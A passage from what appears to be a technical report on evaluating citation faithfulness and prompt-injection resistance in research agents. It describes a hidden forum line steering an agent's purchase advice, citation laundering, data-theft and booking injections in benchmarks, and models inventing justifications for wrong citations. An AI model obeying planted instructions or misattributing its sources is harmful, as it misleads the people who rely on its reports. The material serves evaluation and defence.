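ALCE has such a measure, separate from its citation scores. One of its datasets, ELI5, contains open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, with reference answers. Gao and colleagues had a language model generate three short claims for each question and used TRUE to test whether the system's answer entailed them. Claim recall is the share of these claims that the answer entails. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) applies claim recall unchanged to answers based on video and other media, because the test compares the answer only with the claims and doesn't use the sources.

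For the clinic, a reasonable list would contain six facts, covering each company's price, restore time and outage record. The clean answer includes all six and scores 1.00, while the steered answer includes two and scores 0.33. This score separates the two answers much more clearly than any support score does, and it correctly ranks the clean answer higher.

However, someone has to decide what belongs on the list. If the evaluator had listed only prices and restore times, the steered answer would score two out of four, and the outages would not affect its score. A benchmark author can write the list in advance, but a live system gets questions that nobody has written a list for. It could use a language model to extract the important facts from the retrieved documents, but the list would then depend on which facts the model picked and could not include anything the search had missed. D4 would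 be one of those documents, so an attacker could use it to add facts that favour Alder.

Low coverage is also common without any attack. Claim recall on ELI5 was between 11% and 19% for the ChatGPT and GPT-4 systems that Gao and colleagues tested. Those models are old, and the scores understate how useful their answers were, because three generated claims can't cover every good answer to an open question. Even so, when answers omit most of the reference claims without an attack, one more missing claim is weak evidence of steering.

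The steered answer would probably score well on RAGAS's "answer relevance" despite leaving out the outages, although Es and colleagues designed the score to penalise incomplete answers, among other faults. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer could be responding to, and the score is their average similarity to the real question. The steered answer would lead to questions such as "Is Alder or Birch the better backup service?", which closely match the clinic's question.

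Gao and colleagues tested whether a system could exploit citation scores by returning the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. The citation scores were nearly perfect, and only the low coverage of the reference answers revealed the problem. A developer who reports citation scores without a coverage score has no protection against this, or against an agent that selects a few convenient facts.

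### How accurate are the judges?

Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's judgements agreed with those of human annotators 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% of the time for citation precision. On ELI5, even the best systems left about half of their answers without complete support, though this 2023 result is weak evidence about current models.

Human raters and ALCE's automatic score agreed less when the developers also used the score to choose answers. In one experiment on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the software kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. Human raters put the recall of the chosen answers at 79.3%, compared with ALCE's score of 83.9%. Without this selection, the figures were 74.7% and 75.3%. The selection improved the answers, but it also favoured those that the checker overrated.

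Es and colleagues report higher agreement for RAGAS, at 95%, on an easier task. For questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, RAGAS had to choose the more faithful of two answers, one of which ChatGPT had written without seeing the page. This shows that RAGAS can recognise an answer written without the source, but it doesn't measure how often RAGAS catches a single wrong figure in an otherwise good answer.

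A checker that works well on one dataset may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human labels on 1,610 examples from four datasets, then added a fifth dataset as an outside check. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The table shows three of the eight scorers: a standard NLI model; BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning; and MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents.

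| Dataset | NLI model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (outside check) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. Long answers can't fully explain the poor result, since HAGRID also has long answers and the NLI model came first there. LFQA's evidence passages are much longer than HAGRID's, which may contribute, but doubling the amount of text the model could process did not help. Ding and colleagues leave the cause open. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, though it did not score best on any of the five datasets.

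Choosing the scorer that does best on average across public benchmarks did not solve this problem when Ding and colleagues tested it. They chose a scorer on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, and it fell short of the best one by an average of 0.172. Using the standard NLI model everywhere did better. They recommend labelling a sample of the system's own answers by hand and using it to choose a scorer. This is sensible, but their audit covers judgements of individual claims and doesn't show that a poor scorer would rank whole systems in the wrong order.

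A large language model, Claude Opus 4.8, was a steadier judge. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and produced no usable score for 15% of the sampled items. Using two such judges does not replace human labels. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 examples, they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less with people (about 0.47), so the two models seem to make some of the same mistakes.

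### Wrong passages on the right topic

One likely shared mistake is to assume that a passage supports a claim because it is on the same topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested for this with legal citations, which often name the exact page of a court decision. He took about 2,000 real citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs and corrupted some of them. In the easy version he substituted an unrelated case, and in the hard version he changed only the page number. The models received the text of the cited page and had to say whether it supported the claim.

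The 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. Some of these misses may be correct answers, since another page of the same decision can also support the claim. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88% of the time, so label errors probably explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

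In one example, a lawyer had quoted a decision as saying that courts must analyse statements in context. The substituted page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, but the paraphrase it gave does not appear there. About two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with an invented justification like this. A reviewer who read the explanation without opening the page would probably have accepted it.

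An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the hard examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because it was on the right topic. With this prompt, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs. They also rejected more correct citations, and the false alarm rate rose by 1 to 25 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest rise in false alarms, but it still caught only about half of the wrong pages in court opinions.

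Whether the stricter prompt is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Suppose a document has 100 citations, ten of which point to the wrong page, and GPT-5 performs as it did on court opinions. With the ordinary prompt, it would catch between five and six of the ten errors and wrongly flag about ten correct citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 15. Roughly two-thirds of the warnings would be false alarms with either prompt, so the stricter prompt mainly catches more errors but requires more human review.

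Legal citations are unusually hard to check because lawyers often argue by analogy and the pages of one decision share much of their vocabulary. Web research has similar cases. For example, a long review of Alder may discuss outages in several places, and a checker could accept a passage about how Alder reports outages as support for a claim about how many it had.

### Finding where an unsupported claim began

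When a deep research system produces an unsupported sentence, the developer also needs to know which agent introduced the error. Hirsch and colleagues compare the unsupported sentence in the final report with the material received by the agent that wrote it. If that agent represented the material correctly and carried over its citations, they repeat the test on the agent that supplied the material.

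An agent can make four kinds of citation error: it may write something its inputs do not support, rely on an input that had no citation, omit the citation, or include only some of the citations it needs. Only the first is fabrication, and a single support score can't distinguish it from the other three.

On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The low scores had different causes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which a reader cannot open, and nearly all of its lead agent's errors were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were fabrications, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, which may explain the difference, but Hirsch and colleagues did not test the systems with the same model.

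In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the lead agent, but others began earlier in the pipeline. In one run, a search service's summary described a data-sharing commitment by the US Space Force that none of the retrieved pages mentioned. A research agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles, and the lead agent put it in the report. Both agents had represented their inputs accurately, so checking either one alone would not have revealed the error.

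Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to try two repairs on AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages. The other told the lead agent not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall by about five points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, on 50 questions. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the true gain could be much smaller. The tracing method also matched the human label for only 76% of 50 sentences.

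Tracing follows the passages that support each sentence, so it would trace Alder's price to D1 and its restore time to D2, and report no error. It would not lead the clinic to D4, because the hidden line there supports neither fact.

### What a perfect support checker would still miss

A checker with none of these weaknesses would read saved copies of every page, separate claims correctly and never mistake a related passage for support. It would catch every invented reference, misread source and laundered citation, even when the source supports almost all of a sentence. With a complete list of material facts, it could also report that the steered answer leaves out Alder's outages.

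Checking whether the cited source supports the claim would not catch a poisoned source that is cited accurately, or an unauthorised action by an agent whose answer is sound. If hidden text steered the agent to leave something out, the check could not distinguish that omission from one caused by a poor search or a preference for brevity.

Unused citations would pass as well. To detect those, an evaluator has to change what the model reads and see whether the answer changes.

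## Testing whether the cited source shaped the answer

A support checker gives the same result however the model arrived at a claim. To find cited sources that didn't influence the answer, researchers instead change the retrieved documents and run the model again, or examine the model's internal workings.

### Planting the answer's words in another document

In an early experiment, Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding a few words to a document could make a model cite it. They gave real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered each question with citations. The researchers then took a cited statement from the answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that statement. They asked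 the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document.

| Altered document | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A document the model judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase at the end of a document gives little reason to cite that document, so Wallat and colleagues took these citations as signs of post-rationalisation. The conference version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), summarises the result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current systems in general.

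The 57% is the share of one kind of altered document that the model cited, and it apparently leaves out the 30 to 37% of cases where the original statement did not reappear in the new answer. It is not an estimate of how many of the model's ordinary citations point to documents the model didn't use.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four words from each claim in a retrieved but uncited document and counted every claim, whether or not the words reappeared. The citation moved to the altered document for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web text. Their model, prompt and counting method all differed from the original, so it's unclear which differences explain the lower rates.

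In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

They also ran the same test without the planted words, a control that the first experiment lacked. This control matters most for documents that the answer already cites for another claim. If any citation of such a document counts as a success, the success rate is 79 to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate only reflects how the researchers chose the documents. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11 to 20%.

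Even with this control, a moved citation is ambiguous. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered document does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer only from the documents may be following its instructions. The first citation may also have been faithful. The model could have taken the name of the actor who played the Joker from the article about Ledger, and the planted words could still have changed which document it cited the second time.

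Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited sources measurably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The agents were also given fixed documents, although they had been trained to search for their own.

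### Citation components inside one model

Van Dort and Heuss found further evidence that answering and citing are partly separate processes. Their study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which linked citations to shallow name matching, also found that the decision to cite depended on many components spread across the model's layers. Disrupting a single attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring one head typically recovered only 10 to 30%.

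The researchers then adjusted these components. Multiplying their output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out and barely changed the accuracy of its answers. Reducing the output of a stricter selection of components to 60% removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. If citing depended closely on how the model found its answer, it should be hard to change one without the other.

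However, the separation wasn't complete, because strengthening the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64% on harder questions that required several documents. The experiments show how one model tends to cite, but don't yet provide a way to tell whether a particular citation is faithful.

### Changing a fact in the documents

A more direct way to test for memory is to change a fact and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved documents and asked the question again. For the clinic, an evaluator could change Alder's price from 6 to 9 dollars. The agent used the documents if it now writes 9, and answered from memory if it still writes 6.

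The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest one tested, and reached 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates depend on how far the false year was from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the year was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. A model that rejects an absurd date is counted as answering from memory even though it took the document into account, so small, plausible changes make a better test.

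The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for other claims. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence of where a claim came from.

Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models could not tell claims made from memory apart from those based on the documents. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. This explains well why support checks fail on ordinary documents, but it can't explain their result, because they had removed the remembered value from every document. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims based on the documents. A simple text search for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result therefore reflects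 a weakness in the entailment models, which failed to notice that the value had changed.

This test only works when the answer contains a value that the evaluator can change, and only 132 of 800 long answers to open-ended questions contained one. It also can't check the verdict that Alder is the better choice, because no single value in the documents determines it.

### The deletion test and the causal citation gap

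A deletion test reruns the query with one retrieved document removed to measure how much the answer depended on it. It can be used on any part of an answer, including a verdict. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, and distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it.

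An evaluator could simply compare the old and new answers, but a model that samples its words may produce a different answer even when nothing has changed. Guo instead compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. At one position in the answer, it is

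KL = Σ *p*(*t*) ln [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)],

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* with all the sources present, *q*(*t*) is its probability with one source removed, and the sum covers every possible token. Adding up the results over the whole answer gives the influence of the removed source, written Δ. Guo leaves out the citation markers so that Δ reflects only the content.

Suppose the clinic's agent is about to name its preferred service. With all four documents, it gives "Alder" a probability of 0.9 and "Birch" 0.1. Without D4, it gives "Alder" 0.2 and "Birch" 0.8. The divergence at this position is

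0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

If removing D3 left the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, D3 would have no influence at this position.

Guo then defines the causal citation gap as the largest influence of any source minus the influence of the cited source:

gap = max Δ − Δ(cited source).

The gap is zero if the cited source influenced the answer most. Suppose the deletion test gives these invented results for the steered answer recommending Alder:

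| Source | Influence | Cited in the steered answer? |
|---|---|---|
| D1, Alder's price page | 0.4 | Yes |
| D2, independent review | 0.9 | Yes |
| D3, Birch's data sheet | 0.1 | No |
| D4, forum page | 2.6 | No |

The answer cites two sources, so the evaluator has to choose which one to use in the formula. Using D2, the more influential of the two, gives a gap of 2.6 − 0.9 = 1.7. D4, which the answer never mentions, influenced it more than either cited document did. This gives the clinic a reason to open D4, where it can find the hidden line.

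A large gap doesn't prove an attack. D4 could have just as much influence if a forum user had argued in good faith that a small clinic should care more about price than about a few outages, and the agent had accepted the argument. KL divergence also doesn't show which way a source pushed the answer. To find that out, an evaluator has to read the new answer or measure how the probability of a particular claim changed.

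Measuring the whole answer can also hide a problem. If the agent had cited D4 for a trivial remark, D4 would be the most influential cited source and the gap would be zero. Measuring each sentence separately avoids this, because the sentence about price should depend mostly on D1 and the recommendation mostly on D4.

### Duplicates, memory and sources that work together

Removing a source may leave the answer unchanged because another source contains the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied this in long documents, where a sentence often repeats a figure from a chart. They selected questions that four models had answered correctly and where the document contained a second copy of the fact. When they hid the location that the benchmark listed as the evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they hid every known copy, only 20% to 53%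 did. Each model contributed just 25 to 32 answers, but the drop was large for all four.

If a second review also reported Alder's three outages, removing D2 alone might leave the clean answer unchanged, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't used the outage count. Removing both reviews would show that the answer depends on the count, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, it would not show which review the model had used.

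The model's memory can act as another copy of a fact. If the model knows Alder's price and also reads it in D1, removing D1 may not change the answer. A low influence score can't distinguish an unused citation from a faithful one whose fact the model could also have remembered. Abbas and colleagues tested how well removing one passage at a time identified claims that came from memory, and found an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without all the documents did better, averaging 0.79. They still considered this method too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

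The opposite problem arises when an answer needs two sources together. The claim that Birch had fewer outages than Alder requires both D2 and D3. Removing either could make the claim disappear, so each would seem responsible for all of it.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is designed to divide credit fairly among the sources. It is calculated by adding the sources one at a time, recording how much each changes the result, and averaging those changes over every possible order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the Shapley value with removing one source at a time as ways to decide which text to keep in a model's context. The latter was reasonable on a small computing budget, but the Shapley value was more accurate.

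The Shapley value has a drawback for checking citations, which a simple example shows. Suppose a claim appears (1) or does not appear (0), depending only on sources A and B:

| How the claim depends on A and B | Effect of removing A or B alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is the same whether citing either A or B would be enough or the reader would need both. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator also has to remove A and B together and compare the result with removing each one alone.

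### The cost of repeated runs

Testing the clinic's four documents requires four extra runs. A research agent may read hundreds of pages, and testing individual sentences takes many more runs. When an agent searches in a loop, removing a page could change its later searches, so the evaluator may have to repeat the entire investigation.

ContextCite reduces the number of runs by removing many sources at once. It chooses random subsets of the context and records how likely the model is to produce the original statement with each subset. It then fits a linear model that assigns each source a weight, while pushing most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. However, a linear model adds up separate effects, so it can miss sources that matter only together. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time by using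 a smaller model to narrow down the sources before testing the remaining ones on the full model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on indirect prompt injections. It ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for finding something like the hidden line in D4, although an instruction that takes over the whole answer should be easier to find than one that changes a close decision. Every answer has a most influential source, even without an attack, so an investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look first but not to determine whether an attack took place.

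*TracLLM* (2025) is designed to trace a wrong answer back to the text responsible in a long context, whether that is an injected instruction or false information. According to Guo, this takes minutes per answer, which is acceptable when investigating an incident but too slow for checking every query. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, which record how strongly the model connects each token to earlier ones. These weights may not always be reliable. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, a simple attention score came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

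### Laundered citations in Guo's experiments

Guo used deletion tests to study laundered citations. The experiments covered six small open models and 100 questions from each of two datasets, with three sources per question. An evaluator can check the first three of Guo's four conditions by reading the answer and its sources. Checking the fourth, that the attacker's document influenced the answer more than any other document did, requires a deletion test.

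The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, under two attacks. In the first, the attacker's document contained an explicit instruction. In the second, it contained false information but no instruction.

| Result on 100 questions | With an instruction | Without an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers meeting the first three conditions | 13 | 13 |
| Answers also meeting the fourth | 8 | 5 |
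| Laundered answers the support checker rejected | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Laundered answers the causal check flagged | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| False-positive rate of the causal check | 0.064 | 0.152 |

The first row gives a nominal laundering rate of 13% for both attacks. The causal rate, which includes the fourth condition, is 8% and 5%. In seven of the 13 answers to the attack without an instruction, the trusted source that the model cited was also the most influential. Guo calls these citations honest under the definition of the gap, but they still credit the source with a false claim that it doesn't contain. The model probably used the trusted source for much of the answer and took the false claim from the attacker's document. A single influence score for the whole answer can't distinguish these two influences.

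Guo states in the abstract that the attacker's document was the causal driver "in every measured case". That result comes from a different test, which measured only how much each source raised the probability of the false claim. Guo ran this test on 20 successful attacks of each main type, but not on the strongest attack, the one without an instruction in the table.

Guo also calls defences that examine content "structurally insufficient" and claims in a caption that a laundered citation passes any check of the cited source. The caption contradicts Guo's third condition, that the trusted source does not support the claim. Guo's own checker also rejected nearly all of the laundered citations.

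The checker also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack, a false-positive rate of 0.59. Many of these errors involved sentences such as "this information is from [S2]", which make no factual claim to check. Some of the rejections may have been correct, since the model answered only 46 of the 100 questions correctly without an attack. So this checker is unsuitable for deployment, but a more accurate one could still catch laundering.

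The causal check flags an answer if its gap exceeds a threshold. Guo set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the gaps in answers without an attack, which was zero for this model. The check produced far fewer false positives than the support checker but missed more laundered answers, especially when the attacker gave no instruction. The false-positive rates are not strictly comparable, because Guo measured the causal check's rate on attacked questions. For each flagged answer, the system removed the most influential source and answered again. This reduced laundered answers from 13 to 3 when the attack included an instruction and from 13 to 7 when it did not.

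With only 13 laundered answers per attack, one answer changes the detection rate by almost eight percentage points. An attacker who adapted to the check increased the number of laundered answers from 13 to 21, while the share the check detected barely changed (from 0.46 to 0.43).

The threshold did not transfer well between models. Without any attack, the 95th percentile of the gap was 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B, because these models often cited a source other than the most influential one. With thresholds that high, the check caught no laundering. With a threshold of zero, it had false-positive rates of 0.28 to 0.45. The clinic's gap of 1.7 would raise an alarm on Qwen2.5-VL-3B but fall within the normal range for Phi-4-mini. Developers need to measure the gap on clean answers from their own system before using the check, and may find that no threshold works.

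### Faithful citations to a poisoned source

An agent can cite a poisoned source with perfect causal faithfulness. Suppose the clinic's search also returns the fake review describing ten invented outages at Birch, labelled D5, and the agent writes "Birch had ten outages last year (D5)". The agent writes "twelve" when an evaluator changes the number in D5 to twelve, and drops the claim when the evaluator removes D5. If D5 has an influence of 3.0, the highest of any source, the causal citation gap is 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 because the agent cited the most influential source.

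The citation correctly shows the clinic where the number came from. Rerunning the agent can't show whether the reviewer invented the outages, because that depends on Birch's actual record.

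## Threat models and prompt-injection tests

To check whether cited sources support an agent's answers, an evaluator usually runs the agent on ordinary questions, with no attacker involved, and reports an average. If the agent misquotes a source in one answer out of a hundred, users can expect roughly that error rate. To test security, the evaluator first decides who might attack and what that person can do, then looks for the attack that does the most damage. The average matters less here because attackers choose their targets. A hidden line that works on only one question in a hundred is still enough for the person promoting Alder if that question is which backup service to buy.

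A prompt-injection test score is hard to interpret without a threat model, a description of what needs protecting, who the attacker is, and what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

### A threat model for the clinic's agent

The main asset to protect is the soundness of the clinic's purchasing decision. If the agent can send email and place orders, the clinic's staff list and money also need protection. Luo and colleagues include the resources used for research, since a page could make an agent search endlessly.

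Material crosses a trust boundary when it passes between parties that have no reason to trust each other. Luo and colleagues identify five trust boundaries for a research agent. The clinic's staff send requests across B1, and web pages and search rankings reach the agent across B2. B3 covers advertising slots, search intermediaries and anyone who can watch the agent's queries. B4 is inside the system, where the pages the agent has read influence what it looks for next. At B5, someone reads the report and acts on it. The hidden line in D4 enters at B2, but the clinic is harmed at B5, when it buys Alder.

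Luo and colleagues also define seven levels of attacker capability:

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, because there is no attacker | The agent misreads D2 |
| C1 | Publish new pages | A reseller of Alder puts up its own comparison of backup services |
| C2 | Edit existing pages that other people run | Someone posts the hidden line in the forum thread, D4 |
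| C3 | Insert entries into the search results | A compromised search intermediary adds a page praising Alder |
| C4 | Send requests to the agent | A member of staff asks the agent for something harmful |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or network traffic | An outsider learns that the clinic is shopping for backups |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search service or tool server | The crawling service alters D3 before the agent reads it |

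The levels are presented as ordered from weakest to strongest, but a C5 attacker can only watch and could not have planted anything in D4. The levels are easier to use as a list of types.

The forum poster in D4 is a C2 attacker. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 23 assumed a C1 attacker, three a C2 attacker and none a C6 attacker. Most of these studies therefore concern an attacker who has to get a new page into the search results. The forum poster has an easier job because the clinic's search already returns the thread.

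Attackers also differ in what they know. The forum poster can guess that somebody will compare Alder with Birch, but probably doesn't know the clinic's exact question, its model or the operator's instructions. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should always report what they assume the attacker knows, along with the capability level, because success rates are not comparable otherwise.

Finally, the evaluator needs a goal specific enough for a scorer to check, such as "The answer recommends Alder and does not mention its outages" rather than "Help Alder."

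### Running one injection test

A test of the clinic's agent has five steps:

1. **Choose a user task.** The clinic asks which service to buy, and the evaluator writes down what a good answer should contain.
2. **Choose the attacker's goal.** The answer should recommend Alder and omit its outages.
3. **Place the injection.** It goes in a comment in D4, where this attacker can write. Placing it in D2 would test a different attacker, one who can edit an independent review.
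4. **Run the agent.** The evaluator asks the question many times with the hidden line and many times without it, keeping everything else the same.
5. **Score the runs.** The evaluator applies rules written before the runs began.

An injection tests an agent's resistance only if the agent reads it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that use tools, stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task. It uses these sequences to place injections where the agent will look and where an outsider could realistically write. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) follows a similar rule. In its example of a doctor's reviews, the attacker controls the text of a review but not the reviewer's name or the star rating.

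### Utility and attack success rate

Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task and causes no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

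Suppose the clinic's agent gives a good answer in 90 of 100 clean runs. In 100 attacked runs, it gives a good answer 70 times and the answer the attacker wanted 12 times. Benign utility is 90%, utility under attack is 70% and the attack success rate is 12%. In the other 18 attacked runs, the agent gives neither answer, perhaps because it detects something odd and refuses. An attacker who only wanted to stop the clinic from getting advice would count those runs as successes too, although the agent also fails in 10 of the clean runs.

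If an agent recommends a sensible service but also emails the staff list to an outsider, it fails on utility under attack because of that side effect.

A weak agent can have a low attack success rate without being secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Zhan and colleagues exclude runs with malformed output, since these don't show whether the agent would have resisted the attack. An agent that never opened a forum page would score 0% against the attack in D4, but it would also miss everything useful in the forum posts. Reporting utility alongside the attack success rate shows this trade-off.

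### From the forum post to the answer

Three things have to happen before the hidden line steers the clinic's answer. The search has to retrieve D4, the model has to follow the instruction, and the effect has to survive into the final text. The overall probability is

P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(reaches the output, if followed).

With invented values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the product is 0.06. Out of 100 runs, D4 would enter the context in 40, the model would follow the hidden line in 12 of those, and the final answer would be steered in 6 of those 12. In the other 6, the hidden line would not change the final answer. For example, a subagent might favour Alder after reading D4, while the lead agent weighs all the findings and still recommends Birch.

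Many tests paste the injection straight into the context, which sets the probability of retrieval to 1. On the same agent, such a test would give a success rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. An evaluator who also counted a success as soon as the model began to follow the instruction would report 0.30. The reported rate for the same agent and attack can therefore be 6%, 15% or 30%. The injection rates that developers publish in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, need to be read with the same care.

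Pasting is reasonable for the forum attacker because the search already returns that attacker's thread. It overstates the risk from a C1 attacker, because a new page may never reach the agent.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested only retrieval in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They added five hostile documents per question to a collection of about 5,200 scientific documents and recorded how often at least one reached the top ten results of a search that combined two ranking methods. On 162 long questions, an attacker who knew two random words from the question, about a fifth of its useful words, succeeded 39.5% of the time. The rate rose to 89.5% with four words and 100% with the whole question. These rates would probably be much lower on the open web, where far more pages compete for each question.

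In the same study, adding injection text to hostile documents made little difference to how often a pretrained neural search model retrieved them. Without the text, at least one hostile document reached the top ten for every question in both collections tested. With it, this happened for every question in one collection and 98.8% of questions in the other.

The three probabilities can't come from separate studies. Multiplying Sung and colleagues' 39.5% by another paper's rate for following instructions would mix results from different attacks, document sets and systems. An end-to-end test avoids this by placing the hostile documents in the collection and scoring the final answers.

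*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) was an early test of this kind on retrieval systems assembled from common software. Earlier attacks had focused on raising a document's search rank, but a higher rank did not reliably change the answer. Most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if answers that contained both the correct information and the attacker's version also counted as successes. The models are now old, but the choice of scoring could still change the result by that much. Attacks also worked less well when several documents in the collection repeated the correct information, so a second honest review of Alder might have helped the clinic.

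### InjecAgent, AgentDojo and WASP

InjecAgent is one of three benchmarks that researchers often use to test agents against prompt injection. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Every case begins after the agent has fetched the hostile text, so the score does not depend on retrieval.

In one test case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews tells the agent to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the booking tool and fails if it only replies to the user. Data theft requires two steps, because the agent has to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of the data-theft cases and, when it did, sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time, for an overall success rate of 31.9%. Nearly all the failed attacks therefore failed at the first step.

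Zhan and colleagues also tested adding a standard phrase to reinforce each attacker instruction. The overall attack success rate rose from 24% to 47% against GPT-4 but fell from 11.4% to 3.4% against Claude 2. Both models are obsolete, and the figures are of historical interest only. But because the same phrase can affect models in opposite ways, a test with a single wording can rank two models in the wrong order.

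AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing them within each setting produces 629 security cases. Unlike in InjecAgent, the agent has to plan its own tool calls and solve the whole task. A program then compares the environment before and after the run to check, for example, whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

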